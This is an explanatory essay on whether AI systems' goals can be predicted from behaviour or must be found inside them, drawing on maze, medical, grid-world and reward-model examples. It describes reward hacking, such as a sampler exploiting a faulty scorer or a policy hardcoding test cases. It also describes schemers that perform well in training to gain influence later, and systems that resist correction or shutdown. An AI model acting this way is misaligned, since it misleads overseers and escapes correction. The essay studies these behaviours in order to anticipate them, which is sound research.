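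Turner objects to fitting a reward function to a policy after observing its behavior. He had helped study a network that steered a mouse through mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner during training. Countless reward functions fit the network's behavior in training, including one that rewards the mouse for standing on the bottom-left square in any new maze. Most of these functions don't predict that the mouse will look for cheese, or even that it will go to the top right. Turner had instead asked which behavior training had strengthened. Before seeing the results, he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese once it was there. He says the results matched his prediction.

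A critic replied that a reward function can describe a policy correctly even if no part of the network computes it, just as physical objects conserve momentum even if their labels give the wrong figure. Turner had never denied that one can nearly always fit such a function afterwards. He objected that this comes too late to predict anything. Allowing only simple functions can make the fitted function predictive, but then the predictions depend largely on what counts as simple.

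Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that past behavior does not always determine future behavior, even for a very capable system. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They assume that the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds with its current patients and picks the one it expects to do better. They then give two different internal models of the disease that both match every observation. The success rates below follow from their equations.

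| AI's internal model | Current patients | Patients on a second drug that controls blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| First model | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% |
| Second model | A 40%, B 60% | A 80%, B 40% |

An AI with either model gives current patients treatment B. When patients start taking the second drug, one AI continues with B and the other switches to A. No one can tell from an AI's past choices whether it will switch.

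Both of these AIs choose by comparing expected results. To predict what such a system will do, we also need to know what it believes about the world.

### A Go player with a master behind him

Filan's examples of the bottle cap and the liver show that defining optimization by its effects alone counts too many things as optimizers. Under such a definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were missing or its parts were randomly scrambled. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he argues that this definition also counts too few.

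He borrows a kind of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the killing even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

In Filan's version, he imagines playing the board game Go by thinking through the consequences of possible moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, and will take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, so by the definition he isn't optimizing to win, though he clearly is.

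The four-response example can produce both errors. If someone scrambled the trained policy into one that chose all four responses equally often, the average proxy score would drop from 0.78 to 0.66, so the trained policy counts as an optimizer of the proxy under the definition, although it never compares anything. If the firm instead runs the best-of-16 sampler and has a best-of-1,000 sampler ready to replace it if it fails, removing the first sampler would raise the average score to about 0.9. Under the definition, the first sampler then doesn't optimize the proxy, although it picks the highest scorer every time.

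A reader of Filan's post defended judging optimization by its effects, provided that one may choose a suitable goal. Filan might be optimizing to win by himself, or to have fun, and the definition gives the right answer for those goals. To stop people from inventing a goal that fits any behavior, the reader would allow only simple ones. But the reader admitted that mistaken beliefs cause trouble. For example, Alice might have spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside might have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. If she presses it, the effects suggest that she wants to destroy paintings, so an account based on effects also has to consider what she believes.

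Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* is also about behavior, but it covers how a system behaves when disturbed. Filan thinks it handles the Go case correctly, though perhaps only when he plays a weaker opponent.

### Changing the scorer without retraining

Changing the reward model shows the difference between the trained policy and the sampler, because only the sampler uses the reward model while it runs. Suppose the developers first lower the confident wrong answer's score from 0.9 to 0.1 without retraining anything. They then lower the invented quotation's score to 0.1 as well and retrain the policy from its starting point at τ = 0.1. Finally, a faulty update to the reward model raises the confident wrong answer's score back to 0.9, and again nobody retrains the policy.

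| Scorer | System | Careful | Confident wrong | Invented quotation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained policy | 39.4% | 56.5% | 3.4% | 0.40 |
| Original | Best of 16 | 40.4% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 0.40 |
| Confident wrong cut to 0.1 | Trained policy, not retrained | 39.4% | 56.5% | 3.4% | 0.40 |
| Confident wrong cut to 0.1 | Best of 16 | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.92 |
| Both wrong answers at 0.1 | Trained policy, retrained | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.99 |
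| Both wrong answers at 0.1 | Best of 16 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Confident wrong back at 0.9 | Trained policy, not retrained | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.99 |
| Confident wrong back at 0.9 | Best of 16 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0.0% | 0.44 |

After the first change, the sampler mostly gives careful answers at once, while the trained policy keeps giving the confident wrong answer. Under the new scores, the trained policy averages 0.32, below the 0.50 the untrained policy would get. After the faulty update, the sampler immediately exploits the new loophole, while the trained policy keeps giving careful answers because the behavior it learned earlier happens to be good.

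The sampler adapts only because it calls the current reward model for every question. If it scored drafts with a saved copy of the original reward model, it would search just as much but keep giving the confident wrong answer 56% of the time. A mesa-optimizer may have the same limitation, since its objective is part of its weights. The agent that plans routes to red doors won't start planning routes to blue ones when someone edits the reward. So adapting quickly to a new scorer requires both search and access to the new scores, or at least accurate beliefs about them.

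### Changes in the surroundings

Flint compares a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley with a ball that a robot is moving there. Without obstacles, both balls end up at the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the first ball stops there, but a capable robot lifts the second one over. In Flint's account, a system optimizes more strongly the more kinds of disturbance it can recover from.

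Language models fall somewhere between the ball and the robot. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS 20B move through small grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, as a planner would. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time.

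A system that only planned the shortest route would have no reason to prefer the route with the key. The results look more like planning combined with a habit of treating keys as valuable. The runs with a locked door couldn't have revealed this habit, because planning alone would also favor the route with the key in those runs.

### New exploits

After the retraining in the example, the policy gives the confident wrong answer about once in 2,100 responses. If the faulty update then makes that answer score highly, further training needs about 2,100 draws on average to sample it once, whereas the sampler gives it on 56% of questions from the start.

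The sampler's advantage comes partly from drawing its drafts from the untrained policy. If it drew them from the retrained policy, sixteen drafts would include the confident wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. Search can only select from the candidates its generator produces, so training that makes bad candidates rare also protects a system that searches. But a reasoning model that can run commands and revise its attempts has a much wider range of candidates to draw on.

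*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay about predicting the motives of AI systems, applies the same contrast to language models. It compares three systems that all cheat in training whenever cheating earns more reward. One aims at reward, another wants long-term power and does what training rewards in order to get it, and a third has a patchwork of motives that each happened to raise its score, such as hardcoding test cases. The essay predicts that a competent reward-seeker will find creative new ways to get reward as its abilities grow, while the system with patchwork motives is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from anything in training. These are forecasts, and the essay adds that reflection and communication between copies of a model could change its motives after release.

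### Resistance to correction

Searching doesn't by itself make a system resist its developers. *Two senses of “optimizer”* contrasts a computer that solves large optimization problems very quickly with one that also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may search far more efficiently, but it searches only over solutions to the problem, which don't include switching itself on or off. Search leads a system to resist correction only if its options include actions that affect its developers and its objective gives those actions a higher score.

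The best-of-16 sampler is easier to correct than the trained policy, since changing one number is enough. Flint makes a related point about what he calls retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball somewhere else, but no such change to the ball would make the ball roll to another place. An explicit objective is therefore convenient for developers who can find and edit it, but it is a problem if they can't read it or the system acts to protect it.

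A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the essay's predecessor, ranks schemers, which do well in training in order to gain influence later, as the worst systems for this danger. The commenter would worry even about a schemer with roughly the right goals, because it would still resist correction. The commenter thinks a system seeking only to do well by the standards of its training would more likely than not behave much the same after release as before. All of these systems might search, so the ranking depends on the purpose of the search and how far ahead the system plans.

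A system of fixed habits can be hard to correct for a different reason. It won't resist retraining, but no single part of it contains an aim that developers could change. They have to find each harmful habit and train it away.

### What to look for inside a network

Someone who suspects a habit should look for what triggers the behavior. For the grid agent, that would mean checking whether the symbol for a key makes the agent more likely to move toward it when there is no door. Someone who suspects that the policy searches should check whether the network scores and compares options, and also where the scores come from.

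*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's policy, and the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. This result doesn't show that the agent searches, because a policy can contain the information needed to simulate its environment without using it to compare plans.

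Arghal and colleagues found some of the components of a search in GPT-OSS 20B. From its internal activity they recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. The activity encoded more of the layout and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when it mainly encoded the next move. The experiments don't show whether the model compared several plans.

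Looking for an objective by name inside a system can also mislead. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking only for something yellow. A researcher would find nothing about cheese inside this mouse. They would also find nothing about landing pads inside the network that treats a red surface as a landing pad, although it behaves in training exactly as its designers wanted.

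### What behavioral tests can rule out

Behavior can rule out some future actions with certainty. Bellot and colleagues work out when. In the medical example, the AI's preference for treatment B over A among patients on the second drug is at least

P(controlled and success | B) + P(controlled and failure | A) − 1

where "controlled" means that a patient already has the blood pressure that the drug would produce. The formula counts only what the record shows about such patients and assumes the worst about all the others. In the example it gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI might still prefer A. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that most current patients have controlled blood pressure, that 80% of patients given B are both controlled and cured, and that 60% of those given A are controlled and not cured. The formula then gives 0.4, and an observer can be sure that the AI won't choose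 A.

This guarantee holds only if the tests often included the conditions that come up later. It also assumes that the AI is competent and chooses what it expects to work best, and a policy made of habits may not choose this way.

Tests can also deliberately change something, such as the scorer, to see whether the system responds. A system that responds at once isn't a fixed table of responses, though it may only be following a learned rule, like the network with the two levers. A lack of response proves less, because the system could be searching with an old objective or might not have detected the change. *From personas to intentions*, an essay on the motives of language models, therefore recommends both evidence from inside models and experiments designed to make rival explanations predict different behavior. Neither is enough on its own to decide between all the explanations.

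### Which harms depend on the mechanism

If a system is already doing harm and its conditions won't change, it doesn't matter whether the system searches. A chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous advice harms the same number of people whether or not it searched for that advice. Developers can measure how often it does this and decide whether to release it without answering questions about its goals.

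Whether a system searches starts to matter when the harm depends on how it responds to something new, and search doesn't always make things worse. If the world changes so that an old habit becomes harmful, as when the tree-chopping agent cleared its forest, a system that can foresee the result may stop, while one acting from habit continues. If a new loophole opens, a system that searches using the current score can exploit it before anyone retrains it. The comparison of the three prisoners suggests that search matters most when people are actively trying to stop a system whose objective favors getting past them.
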